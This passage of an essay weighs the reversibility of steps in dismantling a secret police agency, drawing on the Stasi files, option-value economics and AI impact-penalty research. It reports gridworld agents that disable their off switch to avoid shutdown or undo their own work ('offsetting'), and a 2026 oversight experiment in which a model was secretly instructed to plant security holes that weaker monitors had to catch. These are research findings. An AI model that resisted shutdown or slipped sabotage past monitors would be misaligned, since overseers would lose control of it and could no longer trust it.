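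Some of the people the agencies wanted back said no. Molly Hardy was the National Endowment for the Humanities' employee of the year in 2024 and lost her job in 2025. When the agency invited her to an interview the following March, she didn't take the job. One refusal is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an agency can't reverse a dismissal unless the former employee agrees to return.

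Other obstacles came from the government itself. An executive order let agencies hire only one person for every four who left, according to Fowler, Bond and McLaughlin's *Federal agencies are rehiring workers and spending more* (2025). They also found that the agency managing federal buildings had offered jobs back to about 285 of the 600 to 700 property staff it had cut, while officials elsewhere were looking for new offices because the government had cancelled their leases. Courts initially ordered agencies to reinstate dismissed probationary employees, but the Supreme Court suspended those orders, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026). A minister filling in the fourth column of the inventory should therefore include her own government's rules.

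The administration replies that smaller agencies still did their jobs. Gottumukkala argued that capability "is measured by outcomes, not head count", and told Congress that CISA had triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE's downsizing impacts at DOD*, a defence official said the Pentagon had managed the departures carefully and kept filling critical roles. Education officials told GAO that the civil rights office had kept up with its workload and met its mission without the absent staff.

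The reply could be right, since an agency can have more people than it needs. If it does, the difficulty of reversing the cuts hardly matters, because nobody will want to reverse them. The evidence is weak, though. CISA's count of incidents means little without a comparable figure for earlier years. The civil rights office received 9,269 complaints between March and September 2025 and resolved 7,072, about 90% of them by dismissal. Dismissals already made up 81% of resolved complaints in the 2019–20 school year, so the 90% figure alone does not show neglect. But GAO also found that the caseload grew by about 98 cases a week between late June and late September, which suggests the office was not keeping up.

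None of these agencies had joined a coup, and some of the staff who left wanted to go, so the cases offer little evidence on whether to dismantle the Directorate. They are good evidence of how slowly a state recovers staff after it reverses a decision.

### The East German files

Institutions lose records through deliberate destruction rather than gradual decay, often at the hands of employees with something to hide. The best-known example is the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany. As protests grew in the autumn of 1989, its minister, Erich Mielke, issued a first destruction order on 6 November. It covered internal regulations held in the district offices, and headquarters began destroying files shortly afterwards, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Geschredderte Stasi-Akten in der Stasi-Zentrale in Berlin-Lichtenberg (90er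 Jahre)*. The ministry began losing its records before it lost its staff, buildings or legal powers.

Staff shredded, pulped and burned documents. Michigan Public (2012) reported that the shredders ran day and night until they burned out, and that officers then tore up files by hand and stuffed the pieces into sacks.

Ordinary citizens stopped them. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, people occupied offices across the country on 4 and 5 December, after rumours of the destruction spread and a Stasi officer confirmed them in a radio interview. They wanted the archives sealed, and they asked to look inside furnaces, ash bins and the boots of officers' cars. A photograph in *Die Besetzung der Bezirksverwaltung des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit der DDR*, by Große, Sengewald and Sengewald, shows torn files they found in the Erfurt district office. The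 occupations began 28 days after Mielke's order. If the minister leaves the archive unguarded until the end of her 30-day plan, the Directorate's officers will have slightly longer to destroy files.

How much archivists could recover depended on how the officers had destroyed the documents. Nobody can reassemble the shredded paper, and the archive threw out what was left of it in 1991, according to *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents* by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive. The Bundesarchiv estimates the torn material at 40 to 55 million pages in about 16,000 sacks. Archivists can piece together a page torn into halves or quarters. But with nine pieces per page, "the human brain really can't keep up", according to the South China Morning Post's *That's torn it*.

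By January 2026 archivists had wholly or partly restored about 1.74 million sheets by hand from roughly 600 sacks, and computers had restored another 91,000 pages from 23 sacks, according to the German government's report to parliament, *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026). At the pace of the manual work, which began in 1995, the remaining sacks would take about another 800 years.

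In the computer project to reassemble the torn pages, the software could match the pieces, but the scanners could not cope with the volume and too much work still had to be done by hand. Germany had paid the research institute responsible about €6.5 million, according to the Bundesarchiv, before ending the contract in 2023. The Bundesregierung estimates that a new full-scale attempt could cost tens or hundreds of millions of euros, and there is currently no money even for a €3 million pilot. Better technology may yet recover the torn pages because they still exist, but it cannot recover what the Stasi burned.

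The exact amount missing is unknown, but some researchers put it at 10% to 40% of the archive, according to the South China Morning Post. About 1.4 billion pages survive, and the archive still receives some 41,000 requests a year. But the officers had orders to remove evidence of unlawful acts and of people's identities, so the missing pages were probably more useful to investigators than the average surviving one. As early as 1990, a committee checking members of the East German parliament for Stasi links had to qualify its findings because some files were destroyed, incomplete or impossible to find, according to the Volkskammer's minutes (1990).

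In the first half of 1990 the interim government and the Round Table, a forum set up to manage the transition, also agreed to the destruction of more records, including those of the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm. The Bundesarchiv considers that one part of this, the destruction of card indexes on people entering and leaving the country, complied with data protection rules. The minister's fourth step is closer to these decisions than to the officers' panic. She too would be acting openly and for a respectable reason, since the files could ruin innocent people, but the files would be just as impossible to recover.

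Keeping a backup of a digital archive would make its deletion reversible, but the danger of blackmail would remain. If the minister is going to keep a copy, she may as well seal the original instead of deleting it.

### Sorting the Directorate's seven steps

The inventory has to cover combinations of steps as well as single ones, because each step is harder to undo as part of the plan than it would be alone. Switching the interception system back on takes minutes if the operators are still employed, but the plan dismisses them in step 3. Informants might forgive a month without payment, but step 4 destroys the files that contain their names and contact details. Passing the founding law again would then restore the agency without its staff, informants or files.

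The table below rates each step as easy, costly, or impossible to undo. The government could reverse an easy step within weeks and recover nearly everything. Reversing a costly step would take months or years, or leave a permanent gap. Impossible steps are irreversible, meaning the government could not undo them in the time that matters. The times are rough guesses for an invented agency, and the table assumes that the government carries out each step as written in the plan.

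| Step | What it removes | Getting it back | Who could block that | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend domestic surveillance powers | Legal powers, and whatever officers would have learned in the meantime | Days, by a new order | Courts, parliament | Easy |
| 2. Collect weapons | Weapons | Days, if they are in storage; much longer if someone melts them down | Whoever controls the depot | Easy |
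| 7. Repeal the founding law | Legal powers, and the legal basis for budgets and contracts | A week or more, if the votes are there | Parliament, courts | Easy |
| 3. Dismiss all officers | People, skills, informants' handlers, the trust of partner agencies | Days at first; after about four months, new operators need training | The officers, the finance ministry, courts | Costly |
| 5. Stop paying informants | Informant networks and their trust | Weeks for some, never for others | The informants | Costly |
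| 6. Switch off the interception system | Equipment in working order, and the messages it would have captured | Minutes to weeks if it stays intact and operators return; about two years if someone strips it, which is impossible in the time that matters | Operators, suppliers, telephone companies | Costly |
| 4. Destroy the files | Records, evidence, the means of finding informants | Never, without a copy | Nobody needs to | Impossible |

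## Scoring what each step closes off

The inventory shows which of the Directorate's steps the minister could reverse, but not how much she would lose by taking an irreversible one. Burning a duplicate file and burning the whole archive are both irreversible, but burning the archive loses far more. AI safety researchers faced the same problem with software agents, and they use impact measures to score how much an action reduces future options.

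### Why researchers add a penalty

Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to choose the ones that earn the most reward. The agent then has no reason to protect anything its designers left out of the reward. If they reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will learn to knock the vase over. The designers could penalize breaking vases, but then they would need another penalty for lamps, and they could never list everything the robot might break.

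An impact measure replaces the list with a general charge for changing the world:

score = reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The baseline might be the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The deviation is the distance between the baseline and the actual result, and λ is a weight the designers choose.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* contrasts the vase with an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid making the omelette at all. With a penalty instead, the reward for the omelette can justify breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds can't justify walking through the vase. Getting rid of a secret police force also requires ending some things for good, so the minister needs to know which of the plan's permanent losses are necessary and which are avoidable.

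The simplest deviation asks only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, however small, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many situations the agent can no longer reach:

relative reachability penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

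Here b is the baseline, s is the actual situation after the action, and the sum runs over all N possible situations x. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. If there are ten possible situations and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline but only six after acting, the penalty is 0.4. Other versions reduce R the longer it takes to get from s to x. Because the formula counts every gain as zero, newly reachable situations cannot offset lost ones.

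Attainable utility preservation looks at goals instead of situations:

attainable utility penalty = (1/n) × Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

Vᵢ is the best score the agent could achieve on goal i, and n is the number of goals. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the formula penalizes a gain as much as a loss of the same size.

The idea comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which assumes that designers will get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. The correction is useless if a factory robot has already smashed the machine it needs. But a smashed machine hinders many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue a range of goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later described the problem as a game in which the human tells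 the agent the true goal only after it has started acting. The minister is in a similar position to the agent, because she doesn't know what the country will want from the remains of the Directorate in two years. Quasi-option value rests on similar reasoning.

### Scoring three steps

Suppose the minister's staff pick four goals the country may want to pursue and, as a baseline, estimate from 0 to 1 how well it could achieve each one today. They then make the same estimates for two steps from the AI's plan and for one alternative, opening the files to prosecutors.

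| Goal | Today | Suspend surveillance powers | Destroy the files | Open the files to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching foreign spies | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Prosecuting past abuses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Protecting elections | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Restarting a reformed service | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Penalty, counting gains and losses** | | 0.0125 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
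| **Penalty, counting losses only** | | 0.0125 | 0.325 | 0 |

Suspending the powers lowers one of the four scores by 0.05, for an average penalty of 0.0125. Destroying the files lowers the four scores by 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, for an average penalty of 0.325. Both steps take only a signature, but the penalty for destroying the files is 26 times as large.

Turner and colleagues divide the total change by the total the agent could attain by doing nothing, which makes the result easier to read. If doing nothing left the scores as they are today, they would add up to 3.0. Destroying the files would then reduce what the state could attain by 43%, and suspending the powers would reduce it by less than 2%.

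The absolute measure gives opening the files to prosecutors a penalty of 0.075, even though this step makes nothing worse. The researchers penalized gains for a reason that emerged from their experiments, although doing so looks like a defect.

### The early gridworld experiments

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tested these measures mostly in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents were tiny by today's standards, and the experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed several ways a reasonable-sounding measure can produce silly behaviour.

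In one game from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Because eating is irreversible, agents with either of the two measures took the sushi off the belt to stop anyone from eating it when the baseline was the starting state. The researchers call this interference. Similarly, if a court ordered the Directorate to delete files it had collected illegally, a baseline fixed on the day of the coup would reward a minister for obstructing the court.

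In another game, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, where the vase breaks. Many of the agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

Turner and colleagues found that the agent did not need a carefully chosen list of goals. Five randomly generated goals were enough to make it avoid the side effect in their main test. Turner's 2022 thesis extended the method to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules.

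The reason for penalizing gains in what an agent can attain came from games with an off switch. An agent about to be shut down can attain more if it disables the switch, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalize that. With the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for gains as well mostly left it alone. Turner and colleagues had expected this, though one version of their own agent failed the test because it did not look far enough ahead.

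For goals such as prosecuting past abuses, the losses-only measure is better because it doesn't penalize improvements. But it also doesn't penalize the minister for gaining power herself. If she moved the interception system into her own office, she could become much harder to remove while all four scores held steady or rose, so the losses-only penalty would be zero. Her staff should therefore use the losses-only measure for public goals and separately flag every step that adds to the power of whoever orders it.

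### When doing nothing is the harm

The table compares each step with the situation today. Researchers have mostly moved to comparing a step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so that the agent isn't blamed for other people's actions. For an abusive agency, this baseline is the method's weakest point because it treats the agency's continued work as neutral.

Suppose the minister leaves the Directorate alone for a month. Its officers shred evidence and keep spying on the opposition, so the score for prosecuting past abuses falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the score for protecting elections from 0.7 to 0.5. The country has lost an average of 0.15 compared with today, but nothing compared with the do-nothing baseline, because leaving the Directorate alone is that baseline.

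The penalty for destroying the files drops from 0.325 to 0.225, because the officers would have shredded much of the evidence anyway. Sealing the archive keeps the prosecution score at 0.6 when it would have fallen to 0.2, and the absolute measure counts that difference as a penalty of 0.1. The measure would therefore rank leaving the Directorate alone above sealing the archive. Counting only losses removes that penalty, but then the two options tie at zero.

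Researchers know this problem from the example of driving. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so a measure with a do-nothing baseline would not penalize the driver for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* calls safe baselines for such tasks an open problem. It also identifies the underlying assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a large change is probably bad. That may be true of a living room, but it is false of a secret police force that has just joined a coup.

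One option is to return to the starting state as the baseline. This counts the 0.15 that the country loses through inaction, but it brings back interference. Another is the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. It performed best in the gridworlds, but it does not help here because doing nothing is no more neutral in the second week than in the first. It also makes a long series of cuts look harmless. Twenty-six steps with a loss of 0.0125 each would together do as much damage as burning the archive, but none would stand out, so the staff would have to keep a running total.

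A more promising reply is to replace "do nothing" with a default that experts know to be safe, such as "follow the road" for the car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* warns that designing such a default takes time and is not always possible. But the minister has a fairly obvious candidate, a caretaker arrangement in which the surveillance powers are suspended, the weapons are in storage, the archive is sealed, and the officers who catch spies keep working under outside supervision. Suppose the four scores under this arrangement are 0.75, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Counting only losses, the penalty is now 0.15 for leaving the Directorate alone and 0.3125 for destroying the files, so both extreme options look bad, as they should.

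The caretaker arrangement is not a neutral baseline either. Someone who believes the Directorate should close tomorrow will object that every week of supervised operation is itself a harm. Choosing this baseline settles part of that argument in advance, so the choice should at least be public.

The harm of continued abuse can also be counted in the formula's reward term. Ending the surveillance of critics is the aim of the plan, so its value belongs there and not in the penalty. For a robot, this would defeat the purpose of the penalty, which designers introduced to avoid having to put a value on everything. The minister's case is easier because she knows what the Directorate did wrong and can say what stopping it is worth, although she cannot list everything the plan might break.

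People who disagree about that value may still agree about the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, whatever they thought of its merits. A victim of the Directorate and one of its officers might likewise disagree about burning the archive but both call it a drastic step. When people disagree even about impact, Naiff and Goel suggest taking the highest estimate anyone gives. This cautious rule would give a veto to anyone willing to exaggerate, so the minister would need to ask for reasons along with the numbers.

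### Undoing the step or cleaning up after it

Offsetting can also be useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase, so we want it to close the door. The stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to do so, because it penalizes the robot for the future breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The do-nothing baseline does, but it also encourages a robot to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

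It matters whether an agent reverses the purpose of its task or only a by-product. A government that announces the end of domestic surveillance and quietly restores the powers six months later has reversed the purpose. Introducing a dismissed officer's informants to a new handler only repairs a by-product of the dismissal. A minister's staff can usually tell the two apart, although no existing formula does so reliably.

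The age of a change also matters. Naiff and Goel note that reversing an old change can do new harm, because other people have made decisions that depend on it. If the Directorate's best analysts have spent two years building a successor body, restoring the Directorate would mean taking that body apart.

### How much weight to give the penalty

The answer also depends on λ, the weight on the penalty. A step is worth taking as long as λ is below its benefit divided by its penalty. Suppose the staff rate the benefit of suspending the powers at 0.1 and the benefit of destroying the files, which would end the danger of blackmail, at 0.2. The limit on λ is then 8 for suspending the powers and about 0.62 for destroying the files, so at any weight between those figures, the minister should suspend the powers and keep the files. That range is enough to decide these two steps, but for a step whose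 benefit and penalty were both 0.05, she would also need to know whether λ is below 1.

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight as the designers' belief about how wrong the stated goal might be. By that logic, a minister who doubts the AI's plan should choose a high weight. But if she sets it too high, nothing gets done. In the paper's gridworlds, the agent stopped reaching its goal once the weight passed 1.

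The usual method is to start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel doubt that this is always safe. The agent might go straight from useless to harmful, and the people testing it might not notice, because some harms appear only much later.

### Adjusting the weight automatically

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, replaces the fixed weight with one that rises after bad outcomes and falls after good ones. A main AI proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. A panel of weaker AI overseers also scores each action, and the penalty is the total amount by which their scores differ from the scores they give to a cautious default. The software picks the action with the highest usefulness after subtracting λ times the penalty. Once it has seen the result, it updates the weight:

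new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the outcome was bad and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of bad outcomes people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 good outcomes to cancel one bad one.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. After T decisions,

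average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is the weight at which the software always picks the default. As T grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the average loss settles at α or below. This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an opponent has chosen. The proof assumes that the default never does harm and that someone observes each outcome. If the observations arrive late, the guarantee still holds but takes longer to become useful.

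The main experiment used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, with different amounts of effort. The least thorough fix was the default. The most thorough fix had a 50% chance of containing a security hole that the researchers had secretly told the model to insert. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

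Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29% of the problems but let through a security hole in 55% of cases, while always choosing the default solved 12% and let through none. With a target of 5% for security holes, the method let them through in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. With a target of 20%, it let them through in 17.0% of cases and solved 17.7%. This control over the rate of bad outcomes is impressive, given how little the overseers could see. But at the 5% target, the method recovered only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points in problems solved that separate the default from the most thorough fix.

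The results were better in text adventure games with moral choices. In one game, a target of 10% cut ethical violations from 30% to 8.2% of steps and kept 76% of the reward. In another, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the reward from 54 to 49. With the tightest target, 5%, the violation rate was slightly over 6% in both games, apparently because 100 steps were too few for the last term of the guarantee to become negligible. A separate gridworld test, in which the danger varied by season, compared the method's adjustable weight with a fixed one. At almost the same rate of harm, the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. The fixed weight made the agent wait for up to 33 steps in a row in winter, when there was little left to harm.

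The researchers also tried four ways of choosing the default on the software problems, with a 10% target, and the rate of bad outcomes stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. That is reassuring for software, but at least two of the three fixes were always harmless, so the test does not address the Directorate's problem, where the obvious default does harm.

The guarantee also offers little protection for a plan with seven steps. If λ* is 1 above the starting weight, η is 0.3 and the target is 5%, it caps the average loss at 6.4% after 300 decisions, but only at 67% after seven. The software becomes more careful only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the archive has already burned. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes the method as less suited to very rare catastrophes. The method would suit a long run of small decisions with quick feedback, such as reviewing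 thousands of supply contracts, where officials can restore any they cancel by mistake.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies have taken a less mathematical approach, writing down how their models should treat irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model to weigh, among other things, how reversible a harm is. It urges particular caution before destructive actions, on the grounds that the moment before one is usually when stopping to ask a human is most worth the delay.

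OpenAI added a rule on irreversible actions to its Model Spec in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, models acting in the world should minimize and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible approaches, and stay within a scope the user has agreed to. The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), adds that the model should work out which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's summary of its 18 August 2026 update mentions no change to the rule on side effects, so the rule presumably still stands. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects models to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

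These rules fit the executing role better than the planning role. A model with access to the Directorate's servers should stop and ask before it deletes the files, but a model that writes "destroy the files" in a schedule has not destroyed anything. A model that followed the spirit of the rules would flag step 4 anyway, but the minister should not count on it, partly because training does not always produce the behavior that the companies describe in these documents. She can tell the model to mark every step that she could not reverse within a year and to offer a reversible alternative for each.

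### What carries over to institutions

Relative reachability can't be used here in its exact form. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* states that it can't be computed for anything much more complex than a gridworld, and a country is far more complex than that. The measure would also be wrong in principle, because it would count the loss of any situation the state can reach today as damage, including a return to spying on the government's critics. After an abusive regime, permanently preventing that return is one of the aims. Weighting situations by how much people value them would help, but someone would have to decide the weights.

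Attainable utility preservation carries over better because it uses a short list of goals, and the staff can leave out goals that no decent government should pursue. But the finding that random goals are good enough does not carry over. In a gridworld, almost every goal depends on the agent's ability to move, so a penalty based on almost any goal will detect serious damage. Public goals have much less in common, so the penalty depends on who writes the list. If the staff leave out prosecutions, the penalty for destroying the files falls from 0.325 to 0.267. If they instead add 16 goals that the files do not affect, it falls to 0.065.

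The minister should therefore look at the largest single loss as well as the average. Destroying the files still takes prosecutions from 0.6 to 0.1, however many irrelevant goals are added. People outside the ministry, such as prosecutors, election officials and the Directorate's victims, should be able to add goals to the list.

The scores are also guesses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves that errors in the overseers' scores can distort the penalty by up to twice their size, because both the baseline and the result may be wrong. If each of the staff's estimates is within 0.05 of the truth, the true penalty for suspending the powers is at most 0.1125 and the true penalty for destroying the files is at least 0.225, so the ranking holds. If the estimates could be off by 0.1, the ranges overlap and the ranking could be wrong, though only with an unlucky combination of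 errors. A difference as small as the one between 0.06 and 0.08 should therefore not decide anything.

Used this way, the scores help find the steps that need justification. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for guidance instead of just counting against the action. A ministry could do almost the same by sending any step that takes more than, say, 0.2 off a single goal to a named official, who would have to explain in writing why the plan needs it and what the reversible alternative would be. For step 4, sealing the archive and keeping the key outside the ministry would remove most of the blackmail risk with almost no loss to the four goals.

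## Working out whether to wait

The minister also has to decide when to take each step. Dissolving the Directorate could be a mistake this month but the right decision in six months, once investigators know what it really does. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about forests and factories. They found that a project can look worthwhile on the best available estimate and still be worth postponing.

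### Why a good plan may be worth postponing

Two papers from 1974 established the result. One was Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Sunstein (2008) recounts its example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*: the authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging. If they keep it for now, they can still log it later, but once they log it, they can't use anything they later learn about its value. A study that compares only logging today with preserving the forest for ever therefore leaves out waiting to find out more, which may be the best option.

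The other paper, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), was about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often. This argument for waiting holds even for planners who don't mind taking risks.

Waiting to learn more is worthwhile only when the decision-maker is unsure about the outcome, the action is hard to reverse, and something useful will come to light during the wait. Even then, waiting may do more harm than good. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's caution that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh those benefits against the costs in the usual way.

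### The Directorate in two periods

Suppose dissolving the Directorate means carrying out the AI's whole 30-day plan, and waiting means leaving the agency as it is for six months while investigators study its work. The minister's staff score the outcomes in points, where keeping the Directorate permanently scores 0.

Dissolving the Directorate now brings a gain of 10 during the six months, because the abuse stops sooner. The later result depends on whether the country can do without the Directorate, which nobody knows yet. The staff give a probability of 0.7 that it can, in which case dissolving the Directorate brings another 90. If the country needed it, the result is a loss of 160, from unforeseen attacks and years of rebuilding. We first assume that the investigation always finds the right answer.

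| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Directorate for good | | 0 |
| Dissolve it now | 10 + 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 160 | 25 |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, then dissolve it | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 160 | 15 |
| Wait six months, learn whether the country needs it, then decide | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 | 63 |

Waiting six months is worth 63, compared with 25 for dissolving the Directorate today. In six months the minister would know which outcome to expect, and if the country needed the Directorate she would keep it and avoid the loss of 160. The mistake that Henry described is easy to make here. If she averages the later outcomes, dissolving the Directorate in six months seems to be worth only 15, so she dissolves it today.

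Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, breaks the comparison into three parts:

net present value = dissolve now − keep for good = 25 − 0 = 25

quasi-option value = wait and learn − wait without learning = 63 − 15 = 48

simple option value = wait without learning − keep for good = 15 − 0 = 15

The minister should act now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

Since 25 is less than 48 + 15 = 63, she should wait. The 48 comes from learning. The other 15 is there because she could turn the plan down today and still carry it out in six months, even if she had learned nothing.

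People are more likely to forget the simple option value, and it can change the decision. If the early gain were 40 instead of 10, the net present value would be 55. That is more than the quasi-option value of 48, so a minister who compared only those two figures would dissolve the Directorate. But 55 is still less than 63, so she should wait.

Waiting can also be worthwhile when nobody learns anything, provided the step improves with time. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives this as one of only two reasons why delay could be better than acting now; the other is that the decision may be better informed. Suppose a successor body would be ready in six months and would cut the loss in the bad case from 160 to 60. Waiting without learning would then be worth 63 − 18 = 45, well above the 25 from dissolving the Directorate today.

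### Two meanings of option value

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined option value differently, in work on business investment. They compared the best a decision-maker can do when she is free to wait and learn with the best she can do when she has to choose now or never:

Dixit–Pindyck option value = 63 − 25 = 38

This is what the minister would lose by treating the 30-day deadline as fixed. It is also the most she should give up for the investigation, because beyond that she would do better to dissolve the Directorate today.

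Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two concepts were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate, in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of new information and the value of postponement alone. For the Directorate, the new information is worth 48. Postponement is worth −10 because the minister gives up the early gain, so the total is 38.

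The difference matters when someone tells a minister that a decision "has option value", because a positive value is a reason to wait only if it is Dixit and Pindyck's kind. Quasi-option value is never negative, and it can be large even when she should act at once. If the early gain were 60, dissolving the Directorate now would be worth 75 and waiting would be worth 63. The quasi-option value would still be 48, while Dixit and Pindyck's value would be zero.

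Neither figure is an extra benefit to add to the total. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* stresses that the term describes the gain from a better way of deciding. Staff who valued waiting at 63 and then added 48 for its option value would count that gain twice.

### Why the size of the prize may not matter

A quicker version of the calculation comes from Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a paper on why business investment swings so much. Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, concluded that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if

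cost of delay > probability of a mistake × size of the mistake

For the Directorate, the cost of delay is 10, which is less than 0.3 × 160 = 48, so the minister should wait. This rule does not include the 90 points from a successful dissolution. If they became 900, dissolving the Directorate now would be worth 592 and waiting 630, and the gap would still be 38. Bernanke points out that a project with a small positive value may be worth starting today while one with an enormous value should wait.

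This is hard to accept in a crisis, when everyone is talking about the benefits of reform. If those benefits will still be available in six months, they are no reason to hurry. But the rule assumes they will be, and the best arguments for speed are reasons to doubt that.

### What would justify acting now

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | In the example | Acting now is better if | So the threshold is |
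|---|---|---|---|
| Early gain from dissolving now, g | 10 | g + 15 > 63 | g above 48 |
| Probability that the country can do without the Directorate, q | 0.7 | 10 > 160 × (1 − q) | q above about 0.94 |
| Chance of detecting that the country needs it, if it does, d | 1 | 25 > 15 + 48d | d below about 0.21 |
| Cost of restoring it after a mistake, c | 160 | 10 > 0.3c | c below about 33 |
| Chance that delay lets opponents block the reform, b | 0 | 25 > 63 × (1 − b) | b above about 0.60 |

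The second row shows how sure the minister would have to be that the country can do without the Directorate. Dissolving it has a positive expected value once the probability passes 0.6, but waiting is better until it reaches about 0.94. Between those figures, a minister relying on an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would dissolve it too early. Most people who say they are "fairly sure" are probably in this range.

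The third row covers the case where investigators miss the fact that the country needs the Directorate, so the minister dissolves it after six months and suffers the loss of 160 anyway. Waiting would be justified even if the investigation caught the problem only a quarter of the time.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake, particularly if officers persuade them that useless work is vital. Suppose they recognise a needed Directorate 80% of the time but mistake a dispensable one for a needed one 20% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 90 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 160, or 40.8, which is much less than 63 but still more than 25.

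For the fourth row, suppose the minister discovers her mistake soon after dissolving the Directorate and can restore it in full at a loss of c points. If c is below about 33, she could dissolve it now and accept the risk. The timing decision therefore depends on the inventory of how much is lost in reversing each step. For collecting weapons, c is close to zero, so even a small early gain justifies doing it today. Burned files can't be restored, so the calculation must include their entire loss.

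Each threshold applies only when everything else stays the same, so the thresholds can make waiting look safer than it is. Suppose the early gain is 20, investigators have a 50% chance of detecting that the country needs the Directorate, and delay gives opponents a 30% chance of blocking the reform. None of these values crosses its own threshold, but together they make dissolving now worth 35 and waiting worth 27.3.

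### Suspending the Directorate instead

The minister has another choice that both sides of the argument tend to overlook. She could suspend the Directorate, which would mean stopping its operations while keeping its officers on the payroll, its equipment intact and its archive sealed. Suppose this brings the same early gain of 10 and costs 5 to reverse. If the country can do without the Directorate, she makes the closure permanent after six months, and otherwise she reopens it:

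10 + 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 5 = 71.5

Suspension is better than waiting (63) because it stops the abuse sooner. It is also better than dissolving the Directorate now (25) because a mistaken suspension results in a loss of 5, compared with 160 for a mistaken dissolution.

This doesn't depend on the suspension working perfectly. If it stopped so little abuse that the early gain was only 2, it would still be worth 63.5. The loss from reversing it matters more, because it grows as people leave and equipment decays. Assuming the full early gain of 10, waiting would be better than suspending once that loss passed about 33. A suspension that stops the officers' pay could quickly push the loss past 33.

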